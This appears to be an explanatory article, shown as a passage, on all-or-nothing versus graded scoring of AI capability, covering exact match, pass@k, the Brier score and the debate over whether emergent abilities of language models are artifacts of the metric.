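# All-or-nothing task success as a measure of AI capability

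## How a task is scored as solved, partly solved or failed

All-or-nothing task success measures what an AI system can do by scoring each attempt at a task 1 if it meets the whole requirement and 0 if it does not. The success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, that score 1. For example, if a program must pass ten tests, one that passes nine scores 0, the same as an empty file. A graded score can take values in between, such as the share of tests passed or the probability that a model gave to the right answer.

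*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that sudden jumps in the abilities of language models come from the scoring. This started a dispute about which kind of score to trust. Much of the dispute depends on small details of how the models produce answers and how people mark them.

### Tokens, probabilities and scale

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare word, a digit or a comma. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. The model gives the same answer every time if the software always picks the most probable token, but the answer can differ from run to run if the software draws tokens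 at random according to their probabilities, which is called sampling.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it. Suppose a model that writes one digit at a time is given "15 + 23 =". It assigns a probability of 0.8 to "3" as the first digit and, given that "3", 0.5 to "8" as the second. Ignoring the token that ends the answer, the probability of "38" is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

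Researchers describe a model's scale by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the amount of training data in tokens, and compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists these figures for the models of the period. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens, so compute rose with size, from about 2 × 10²⁰ operations to about 3 × 10²³. But a model with more parameters doesn't always take more compute to train. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but took about the same compute because DeepMind trained it on roughly four times as many tokens.

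### One task, many scores

A task is a piece of work, such as adding two numbers or writing a function. A score is a rule that turns the result into a number, and one task allows many rules. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the rule into the definition of a measured ability:

A = E[m(M, x, y)]

Here M is the model, x is a question from a chosen pool, y is its reference answer, m is the scoring rule, and E is the average over the pool. Replacing m with another rule makes A a different quantity, even if the model and the questions stay the same.

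The paper that introduced APPS, an early programming benchmark, reported both the share of problems its programs solved completely, called strict accuracy, and the share of individual tests the same programs passed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported only strict accuracy. Chen and colleagues wrote that the APPS paper had included the second measure only to reduce statistical noise, because strict accuracy was so low.

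Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy are two common all-or-nothing scores. Exact match gives 1 if the output is the same string as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Applied literally, it marks "thirty-eight" wrong when the reference is "38", so careful graders convert answers to a standard form first. Multiple-choice accuracy gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. Guessing among four options therefore scores about 25%, while guessing under exact match scores close to zero.

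Code is usually scored with unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and compare the results with the right ones. Exact match would not work because many different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 Python problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and released them as the benchmark HumanEval. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem.

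Token edit distance is a graded score that counts the tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the output into the reference answer, so a perfect output scores zero.

Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer. In the example above it is ln 0.4, or about −0.92, and a model certain of the right answer would score 0. Reversing the sign and averaging over tokens gives the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces. Log-likelihood measures only the probability of the reference answer, not anything the model wrote, so computing it requires access to the model's probabilities.

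The Brier score also grades probabilities. It sums the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. It can rank models differently from multiple-choice accuracy, as an invented example shows. Model A gives the correct option 0.30 and the three wrong ones 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. Model B gives the correct option 0.45 and the wrong ones 0.50, 0.05 and 0. Model A's top choice is right and model B's is wrong, so A gets 1 for accuracy and B gets 0. But A's Brier score is 0.655 and B's is 0.555, which makes B the better model by that measure. B also does better on log-likelihood, because it gives the correct option a higher probability.

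Benchmarks with long tasks usually score each task by the share of criteria met. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer tasks for agents, which are models that carry out work through a series of actions. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, e-mails and bank records. After each task, a program compares the computer's final state with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. *OSWorld 2.0* finds pass/fail scoring too coarse on its own, because it gives the same 0 to an agent that makes no progress and one that misses only the last verification step. The benchmark still uses full completion as its primary measure.

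*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which ran its own agent on these tasks, defines binary accuracy as the share of tasks with a final score of 1, and partial accuracy as the average of the fine-grained scores over all 108 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the best system in the original tests, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8% on the same runs. The choice of score can change which model is ahead. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), written by the developers of a rival model, reports 21.2% completed and 53.3% partial for their largest version, which is ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on completed tasks but behind on partial score. The gap in completed tasks is smaller than one task out of 108, so that ranking is unreliable.

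### Three answers to 15 + 23

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defends exact match using the sum 15 + 23 and the wrong answers 37 and −2.591. These answers are also useful for testing the scores themselves. The edit distance below counts each character as one token.

| Answer | Exact match | Numerical distance from 38 | Edit distance from "38" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
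| 37 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −2.591 | 0 | 40.591 | 6 |

Exact match treats the two wrong answers alike. Both distances put 37 far ahead of −2.591, which fits the intuition that 37 is a near miss. (The 6 comes from replacing two characters and deleting four.)

The distances agree partly by luck. A fourth answer, 98, is one replaced digit away from 38, so by edit distance it is as good as 37, but numerically it is off by 60, which makes it worse than −2.591. Edit distance also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If "37", "38" and "591" are each single tokens, −2.591 is four edits away instead of six. Giving partial credit for a sum requires deciding what counts as partly right, because the rules of arithmetic don't define it.

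### What "threshold" can mean

Writers on both sides use "threshold" to mean an all-or-nothing verdict on one attempt, a cut-off on a measured quantity, or a success rate above which they say a model has an ability. An argument that holds for one of these often fails for the others.

A single attempt is the simplest to score. If the correct answer is 38, the marker accepts 38 and rejects anything else, with no partial credit.

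A cut-off needs a measurable quantity, such as running time, and a person chooses where to set it. Chen and colleagues stopped programs after 3 seconds. Their model Codex solved 3.70% of the interview-level APPS problems, with 1,000 attempts at each. The figure rises to 7.94% if programs that ran out of time but gave no wrong result also count, so more than half of the successes under this looser rule depend on ignoring the time limit.

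*KernelBench* (2025) scores code for graphics processors using an adjustable speed threshold. Its measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the model's code is correct and more than p times as fast as the standard PyTorch version. When p is 0, only correctness counts. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) applies the same measure to physics simulations but sets its highest threshold at 1.05 instead of 1, because a speedup barely above 1 could be timing noise. To pass at that threshold, correct code must run more than 5% faster than the reference. *HPC-Bench* (2026) reports both the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct and fast enough, and the expected best speedup among the k attempts. Incorrect code counts as zero speedup, so the speedup measure still includes an all-or-nothing test of correctness.

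Zhao's model of a binary ability treats success as a hidden continuous score crossing a threshold. This is literally true of running time, where the score is in seconds. For 15 + 23, someone first has to choose the score, and reasonable choices give different results. The answer 98, for example, has one of its two digits right but is off by 60.

The remaining sense of "threshold" concerns many attempts, and it only makes sense once the verdict and the success rate are clearly apart.

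### Verdicts and success rates

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single sample from Codex has a probability of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, respectively, of passing the tests. Each sample either passes or fails, but the success rate on a problem can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because sampling produces a different program each time.

It also depends on how many tries the model gets. Chen and colleagues report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes. To estimate it they draw n samples for each problem (200 in their tests), count the c that pass, and compute

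pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen samples are failures. They then average over problems. On the hardest of the three printed problems, a hundred tries at 0.005 each would give about a 39% chance of at least one success.

The success rate on HumanEval also rises gradually with model size, even though each sample is scored 0 or 1. With one sample per problem, Codex models solved 2.0% of problems at 12 million parameters, 5.1% at 42 million, 13.2% at 300 million, 21.4% at 2.5 billion and 28.8% at 12 billion. These averages don't show how success is spread across problems. A model with a 30% rate could always solve the same three problems in ten, or it could solve each problem three times in ten, and the difference matters a lot to a user who needs one particular problem solved.

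Low success rates are also easy to miss. Schaeffer and colleagues put a test's resolution, the smallest difference in success rate it can detect, at 1 divided by the number of questions. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about 61% of the time, and would then look unable to do the task.

### Emergent abilities

People say that a model can add when its success rate on sums passes a threshold, which they have to choose. The 2022 paper that set off the dispute depends on such a choice. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and they infer that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In practice they looked for tasks on which performance stays near random up to some scale and then climbs well above random. On arithmetic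 problems with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters.

Whether a task counts as emergent depends on how "near random" and "well above random" are interpreted. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large crowd-sourced benchmark, by hand. They acknowledged that the label was potentially subjective, and two of them had to agree on every task they marked as emergent. Scoring well above random is also a modest standard for many uses. A model that answers 40% of four-option questions correctly is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but it is still wrong more often than right.

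Wei and colleagues also plotted a graded score, cross-entropy loss, alongside the usual measures for six of the BIG-Bench tasks, using Google's LaMDA models. One task was to recover a word from its scrambled letters. The smaller models almost never produced an exact match, but their loss on the correct word fell steadily with model size. Cross-entropy loss therefore showed improvement among models that exact match scored as unable to do the task. Both results are accurate, and which score better measures what a system can do may depend on the purpose.

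## The 2023 claim that all-or-nothing scores made the jumps

By 2022, adding three-digit numbers was a standard example of an emergent ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites success rates of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The first two rates seem to give little warning of the third. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a larger model might likewise acquire a dangerous ability with no sign of it in smaller ones.

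The BIG-Bench paper had already reported that on tasks where accuracy jumped, the log-likelihood of the right answer improved smoothly with scale, and it discussed whether the jumps came partly from the scoring. Wei and colleagues also plotted loss curves for six tasks, and on all six the loss fell even among the models that scored close to random.

Even so, Wei and colleagues thought the scoring was at best an incomplete explanation. Many of the tasks with jumps were multiple-choice, so the lack of partial credit for long answers couldn't explain those jumps. Three tasks with written answers jumped under every score BIG-Bench offered for them, including scores that give partial credit. The loss curves also couldn't be used to predict the model size at which accuracy would start to rise sharply.

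Researchers already knew that a graded score could improve smoothly while accuracy jumped. Schaeffer and colleagues added a mathematical model of how this happens and a set of predictions to test it.

### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

The model starts from scaling laws, the finding that a language model's loss tends to fall as a power law when the model, its training data or its compute grows. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the average loss per token is

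loss = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. They say that their argument doesn't need this exact formula. Since the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct one, that probability is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which climbs towards 1 as the model gets larger. Now suppose that the answer has L tokens and that exact match requires all of them to be right. If the model's chance of getting each token right doesn't depend on the others, then

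accuracy ≈ p^L

Token edit distance instead counts the wrong tokens, and the expected number is

expected edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

This ignores surplus and missing tokens, which can only increase the distance. (The paper's appendix prints L(1 − ε) with ε as the probability of an error, which should be Lε.)

Here are both scores for an answer of five tokens:

| Probability of each token, p | Accuracy, p⁵ | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
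|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 removes 1.5 wrong tokens, and so does raising it from 0.5 to 0.8, so the two steps are equally large by edit distance. But the first step adds 3 percentage points of accuracy, while the second adds 30. The first step is also easy to miss, because at p = 0.2 a tester would need about 9,400 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer.

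Researchers plot model size on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the size by the same factor. On that axis, the predicted accuracy curve for five tokens has the same shape as the curve for one token but lies further to the right, so the fifth power doesn't make it steeper. If a tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss, for example, a model must be about 210 times larger to do as well on five-token answers as a smaller one does on one-token answers. Edit distance follows the one-token curve, so it starts to improve at sizes where five-token accuracy is still close to zero.

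The formula alone therefore gives a smooth S-shaped curve. A sudden jump also requires gaps in the data, and Schaeffer and colleagues name two: too few test questions to measure the small models, and too few large models. When they ran their tests in March 2023, OpenAI offered four GPT-3 models to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, so a plot could show a jump between them even if the underlying curve is gradual.

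The three-digit sums from 2022 allow a rough check. In this model, minus the logarithm of accuracy is a power law in N. It is about 4.6 at 6 billion parameters (1% accuracy) and 2.5 at 13 billion (8%). Extending that trend to 175 billion parameters gives an accuracy of about 72%, close to the actual 80%. On this reading, the rise from 8% to 80% is about what we should have expected. But the calculation was made after the fact, uses three rounded numbers and is very sensitive to the smallest one. If the smallest system's true success rate was 2% instead of 1%, the forecast drops to 56%, and a test of 100 questions can't reliably distinguish 1% from 2%.

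Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer can be a single token. Accuracy on a question goes from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable. Suppose a question has two options, and as models grow, the probability they give the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.49 to 0.51. Accuracy on that question is 0, 0 and 1, while the squared error (the two-option form of the Brier score) falls gradually from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.24. Accuracy on a whole test jumps this way only if many of its questions cross that threshold at about the same model size.

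The assumption that tokens are independent is wrong, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote. They add in the appendix that the chance of an error also varies between tokens. They defend the approximation on the grounds that it produces curves that look like the published ones, but the approximation limits how far one score can be converted into the other. A model that gets all five digits right in 80% of sums and all five wrong in the rest makes one wrong token per answer on average, the same as in the table's row for 0.8, but its accuracy is 0.8, not 0.33.

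### Rescoring the arithmetic of GPT-3

If the mathematical model is right, switching from accuracy to edit distance should turn a jump into a gradual improvement. Adding test questions should show that small models' accuracy is low but not zero. Each extra token in the answer should also cut accuracy by about the same factor and increase edit distance by about the same amount.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having the four public GPT-3 models multiply two two-digit numbers and add two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring, so the models' behaviour can't account for any difference between the curves. With answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply at the largest model size, while edit distance on the same answers improved steadily. Answer length also affected both scores roughly as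 predicted.

Then they generated more test questions and found that all four models, even the smallest, had above-chance accuracy on both tasks. This matters for the definition Wei and colleagues had used, because the smaller models did have the ability on these tasks, in the sense that they got some answers right, but too rarely for a normal-sized test to detect it.

Berti and colleagues are not convinced, pointing out that the edit-distance curves are irregular in places and that Schaeffer and colleagues claim a "qualitative" match between curves and model without error bounds or a statistical test. They also object to the logarithmic accuracy scale in the plot of the enlarged test, which makes a rise from 1% to 10% look as large as one from 10% to 100%. On several of the longer answers, accuracy still went from under 10% to nearly 100% between the mid-sized models and the largest, and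 they ask whether that isn't a significant jump.

The gain is large, and the logarithmic scale makes it look smaller. That scale is still the right one for checking whether small models ever succeed, since 0.1% and 0% look identical on an ordinary plot. The GPT-3 test supports the claim that success was rare before it was common. It can't establish how smoothly success rose, because it covers only four model sizes and the largest is 26 times the size of the second largest.

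### Which scores had the jumps in BIG-Bench

Most of the other models with reported jumps were private in 2023, so nobody outside the companies could rescore their answers. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used the published BIG-Bench results to check which scoring methods showed jumps. If the jumps came from the models themselves, they should appear under any reasonable scoring method.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" began with the emergence score, a formula from the BIG-Bench developers. The score is the gap between a model family's best and worst results on one task, divided by the typical change from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). It is high if most changes are small and one is very large, and negative if the worst result comes from a larger model than the best. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench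 produced a high score for any task and model family.

The result depends on what counts as a high emergence score. Berti and colleagues put the paper's cut-off at 100, which they consider too strict, and suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also qualify. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The best and worst differ by 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. This is below even their suggested range, although most people would call the last step a jump, which suggests that the formula detects jumps poorly when a family has only a few models.

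A second count avoids this problem because it uses human labels. Wei had published a list of 137 emergent abilities, including the BIG-Bench tasks that he and his co-authors had sorted by hand. In these labels, emergent abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics. Two all-or-nothing scores, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

The 92% would mean little if BIG-Bench used those two scores for nine tenths of its tasks anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often applies several scores to the same task, so the jumps could have appeared under the others. They also warn that, with so many curves to compare, some will look like jumps by chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give up to about 88,000 curves, though the paper's estimate is about a million.

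In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that some jumps remain under BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit by comparing the words and phrases in an answer with those in a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in their appendix that these scores also change sharply. BLEU multiplies its match scores for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. A three-word answer identical to its reference gets 0 because it contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

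This is a fair answer for BLEU and ROUGE. It also narrows the claim, because a score must now change roughly in proportion to the number of wrong tokens to remove a jump, and partial credit alone isn't enough. Wei and colleagues had seen the same jumps under BLEURT, a trained model's rating of how similar two texts are, and the appendix doesn't discuss that score.

### LaMDA under the Brier score

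Google's LaMDA was the only private model with public outputs, which BIG-Bench had published. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The paper shows four tasks, but Berti and colleagues say that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had no jump under the original score either.

The problem with this test is that a Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge, as Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On four-option questions whose right answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 has a much better score of 0.75, but neither has learned anything about the questions.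 By their reckoning, only the largest LaMDA model beat the score for uniform guessing on the four tasks. They also found that some jumps in their own models remain under graded scores.

This objection fits a 2022 finding by Wei and colleagues that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on their multiple-choice tasks. Part of the smooth improvement in the Brier score may come from models becoming less overconfident in their guesses as they get larger. That makes the LaMDA result weaker evidence than the arithmetic result, where a lower edit distance at least means that more of the digits were right.

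### Making jumps on purpose

In the last set of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported jumps. They trained small networks of increasing size to recognise handwritten digits, and the share of digits recognised rose gradually with size. They then rescored the networks, giving 1 for getting K out of K digits right and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly as size increased, especially when the plot included only a few sizes. As with tokens, the probabilities multiply, so a network that recognises 90% of single digits gets ten out of ten right about 35% of the time. Independence is a reasonable assumption here because the digits are separate test images.

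They did the same with transformers, the type of network behind language models, on the task of labeling short sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, while the share of three-character sequences labeled entirely correctly appeared to jump.

A third experiment used a cut-off instead of a sequence. The networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as they got larger. Schaeffer and colleagues then counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cut-off. With some cut-offs, the share of reconstructed images rose sharply at a certain network size.

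These experiments prove that a scoring rule can produce a jump from gradual improvement, but they can't prove that this caused any particular jump in a language model. The evidence that it did is limited to the rescored output of two model families, GPT-3 and LaMDA, on a handful of tasks.

### What the paper concludes about prediction

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their claim between versions of the paper, which won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the final version, it is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", which fits the evidence better. In both versions, they wrote that language models may still have emergent abilities. In the final one, they also discussed a rival theory, in which the power law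 itself changes at some scale and the jumps are real, and accepted that the two explanations could be true of different abilities.

The final version also gives advice on forecasting that the preprint lacks. Researchers who want to predict how performance will change with scale are probably better off with continuous or linear scores. Those who prefer an all-or-nothing score may need a lot of test data to measure it accurately at low success rates. Either way, Schaeffer and colleagues advise them to treat the task and the score as separate choices and to consider how each score transforms the error rate.

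They showed that the relationship between accuracy and edit distance on the same answers roughly fits the formula, but none of their experiments used the smaller models' results to predict a larger model's accuracy and then compared the prediction with the outcome. Forecasting accuracy on a new task would also require knowing how p changes with scale on that task and how far the errors depend on each other. Wei and colleagues had run into the same difficulty in 2022, when smooth loss curves didn't help them find the size at which accuracy would rise.

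The suddenness of emergent abilities is still disputed, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the 2023 paper as the reason. The 2023 paper doesn't argue that accuracy is the wrong goal. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether people themselves judge answers by a threshold.

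## The reply that a correct result is what people want

Wei answered the mirage paper in a blog post in May 2023. He agreed that some abilities that appear suddenly under exact match improve smoothly under another score. But he argued that the jumps still matter, because for many tasks people want a correct answer and have little use for a wrong answer that is slightly closer to correct.

### Wei's argument

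The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For many tasks, exact match measures what people ultimately want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else.
2. Researchers work to raise benchmark scores, so benchmarks should measure the behaviour that people want.
3. A jump in the score that measures the wanted behaviour is significant, whatever other scores do.
4. Therefore, smooth improvement on another score doesn't rebut the significance of emergent abilities.

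Wei doesn't spell out step 3, but the conclusion depends on it. Someone could agree that 38 is the only useful answer and still think a jump matters only if something changed abruptly inside the model. Step 3 rules this out by defining significance in terms of use.

It is true that if a benchmark gave nearly full credit for 37, a team could raise its score by making wrong sums less wrong, which doesn't help anyone who needs the sum. But a score used to guide research must also change when the model improves. If a model gets no answers right before or after a helpful change, exact match gives it 0 both times, so the team can't distinguish useful changes from useless ones. This supports using exact match to define the goal and a graded score to guide research toward it, much as OSWorld 2.0 reports completed tasks alongside checkpoints.

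Wei concedes that a smooth surrogate measure would be "very significant" if it helped researchers predict the success rate, though he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. To test this, he suggests taking the accuracy and cross-entropy loss of several small models, extrapolating the loss to a large model, and converting that loss into an exact-match score. He notes that the extrapolation is sometimes possible. Models with roughly a thousandth of GPT-4's compute were enough to predict its loss on some evaluations, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. The conversion is harder because small models that all score zero on exact match provide no information about how accuracy depends on loss.

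Wei also concedes that the success rate might rise continuously if someone trained models of every size. It seems unlikely that a model with 1,000,000 parameters would have 50% accuracy and one with 1,000,001 would have 90%. But nobody trains models of every size. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each about eight times as many as the last, so users could only see how accuracy changed between those sizes. He argues that even with every size available, extending the flat part of the curve wouldn't predict the rise.

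So Wei's argument is about which quantity to forecast. It gives no reason to think that the model itself changed abruptly, and it doesn't depend on such a change. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, complains that debates over metrics miss the fundamental nature of emergence, which he considers a property of complex systems like those in physics and biology. He may be right about neural networks, but someone who wants to know when a model will add correctly doesn't need to settle that question.

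### Tasks whose steps must all succeed

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a different reason for caring about all-or-nothing success in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He starts with an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. As she trains, the height of her jumps increases gradually, but her chance of clearing the hurdle increases sharply.

Suppose the athlete's jumps vary around their average height with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. She clears the one-metre hurdle 2% of the time when her average is 90 centimetres, 16% at 95, 50% at 100, 84% at 105 and 98% at 110. Her jumping does not suddenly improve when her average reaches one metre. Anyone who measured her jumps and knew the height of the hurdle could have predicted her success.

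So far, Barak agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues, and he praises their paper. But he doesn't conclude that all emergent abilities are mirages, because many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a series of steps that must all be right. Language models often write out their intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought, and one wrong step can make the later ones wrong too. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time gets every step right in only 36% of 20-step chains.

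This is the formula from the mirage paper, with steps of reasoning in place of tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues imposed the all-or-nothing rule themselves when they gave their image networks credit only for recognising every digit in a set, since nobody needed those unrelated digits to be right together. In a long calculation, the requirement comes from the task, because the seventh step uses the result of the sixth. Credit for the first six steps may be informative, but it doesn't give the user an answer.

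Barak's point better explains why success comes late than why it comes suddenly. He plots the chance that all the steps succeed against the chance that a single step does, and that curve gets sharper as steps are added. But when accuracy is plotted against model size on the usual logarithmic scale, extra steps only move the curve to the right, as extra tokens do in the mirage paper's formula.

Barak also argues that people often don't know how to break a task into simpler, predictable parts before they have solved it. They can divide a sum into digits, but they have no comparable list of parts for an unsolved research problem. He therefore expects that even someone who could predict a model's loss exactly might not know which tasks it would solve that a model with a tenth of the compute couldn't.

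An experiment by Barak and five co-authors illustrates this. They trained networks to compute parity, in this case whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string is odd or even. Both the error and the loss fell abruptly, but the networks' weights on the relevant positions changed more gradually, so they are a smooth measure of progress on this task. However, to track those weights, a researcher has to know which positions are relevant, and finding them is most of the task.

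### Loss and useful work

A similar objection came up on LessWrong, a discussion forum, after Matthew Barnett posted a link to the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on 2 May 2023. Barnett thought the result could help people forecast dangerous abilities. A commenter replied that smooth curves were of little use without a known relation to the tasks people care about. For example, the commenter didn't know at what perplexity a model could reorganise a large program on its own without changing what the code does.

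Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Researchers can forecast perplexity with some confidence, but they can't tell from it alone which jobs a model can do.

The commenter quoted a longer attack on such forecasts by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Gwern was discussing bits per character, a closely related measure, on a standard collection of text called the Penn Treebank. He wrote that you can't tell from the scores that a model will be useful at 0.80 when it is largely useless at 0.90. He imagined questioning a forecaster who can extend the trend line indefinitely but can't say when models will solve well-known pronoun puzzles or how much economic value the next 0.01 bits will bring.

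Gwern does not object to graded scores in general. He accepts Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from wins and losses, as a measure of progress in Go, because there the rating is the objective. He also believes, though he offers no test, that loss is so smooth because it averages over hundreds or thousands of improvements that each come in a burst. If he is right, loss can be smooth even when progress on any one task is abrupt.

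All this is a strong objection to forecasting from perplexity on general text, but a weaker one to the scores that Schaeffer and colleagues used, because edit distance on sums at least measures performance on sums. The conversion from edit distance to the share of sums that are right is still missing. Slides from a Stanford reading group in March 2026 raise this narrower doubt, stating that it is unclear whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities.

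Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, also reject the change of score. They want to know about target metrics such as exact match, and they write that the alternative scores "could not explain the sudden increase in target metrics". Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because the mirage paper's formula offers an explanation, and Hu and colleagues derive a similar one themselves. But their practical complaint is sound, because a graph of edit distance doesn't show what the exact-match score will be. They kept the pass/fail requirement and measured very low success rates directly, by drawing up to 100,000 samples per problem.

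Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, considers the abilities still unpredictable in one sense, because the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will improve abruptly, or when (*How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Quanta Magazine, 2024).

### Objections to exact match as the goal

Wei's case depends on exact match being what people want, and several people on LessWrong doubted this. The dispute began when a commenter there defended accuracy as a "natural" score, because researchers had chosen it before they knew how results would change with scale and because it often corresponds to real-world rewards. The commenter thought token edit distance looked like something picked afterwards to make a known jump disappear.

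Another commenter replied that edit distance and the Brier score are hardly less natural, because someone could easily want to reward nearly correct answers without having heard of emergence. This commenter thought multiple-choice accuracy was fairly natural but exact string match less so, and expected the graded scores to keep showing continuous progress on most benchmarks. The response was to ask what these scores had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since they were introduced.

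That is a fair question about forecasting, but the order in which people invented the scores doesn't show what users want. It matters more whether an answer that differs from the reference would still be useful. When the task is to unscramble a word, only the reference answer is useful. But one of Wei's examples of a jump is transcribing English into the phonetic alphabet, and a passage with one wrong symbol is still readable. Requiring an exact match over the whole passage would set a higher standard than most readers need.

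People also give each other partial marks. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author of the mirage paper, suggested to Quanta Magazine that a score could measure how well a model predicts the first digit of a sum, then the second, then the third. The article's example is 100 + 278, where 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34. Under Koyejo's method, 376 would get credit for two of its three digits.

A schoolteacher might well give marks for 376, especially if the working showed a sound method and one slip. But the teacher doesn't need the answer itself, and uses the marks as evidence of what the pupil has learned and how well they are likely to do on the next sum. Partial marks are therefore a surrogate measure, and Wei has already said when he would accept one. They are worth giving to a model if near misses are evidence that correct answers will follow.

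The next objection applies to both kinds of score. Another comment in the LessWrong thread notes that many benchmarks test things that aren't useful, and that the mirage paper's smooth curves come from these. The jumps do too. Nobody needs a language model to add 15 and 23, since any phone can do it. Researchers ask for the sum to learn about an ability that matters elsewhere, perhaps in keeping accounts or checking an invoice.

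This weakens Wei's first premise more than the complaint about exact strings does. If the benchmark item has no value in itself, an exact match on it is also a surrogate for success at some real job. It may be a better surrogate than edit distance, because the real job also requires correct sums, but that has to be shown for the particular job and doesn't follow from 38 being the only correct answer to 15 + 23.

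A further objection is that even if an ability arrives abruptly, it matters whether anyone can predict when. A commenter thought it would be worrying if models were forecast to become competent at hacking suddenly at 10²⁸ operations of training compute, but much more worrying if nobody could predict the level at which this would happen. On this view, a smooth surrogate would be very valuable even if Wei is right that only the finished result counts.

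The usual answer is that smoothness is easy to produce in hindsight, because anyone who already has a rising curve can find a transformation that makes it a straight line. A forecaster has to choose the transformation before seeing the result, and early data may not be enough to determine which one to use. Another commenter doubted that anyone can reliably predict an S-shaped curve before its steepest point.

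By this stage the two sides disagree less than they seem to. One comment proposes that the emergence of an ability is a mirage if and only if extrapolating a smooth surrogate can predict whether the model now in training will have that ability. Wei's concession amounts to nearly the same test. I object only to the word "mirage", because when a model goes from failing to succeeding, its users get something new even if its developers knew when it would happen.

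### When a near miss has value

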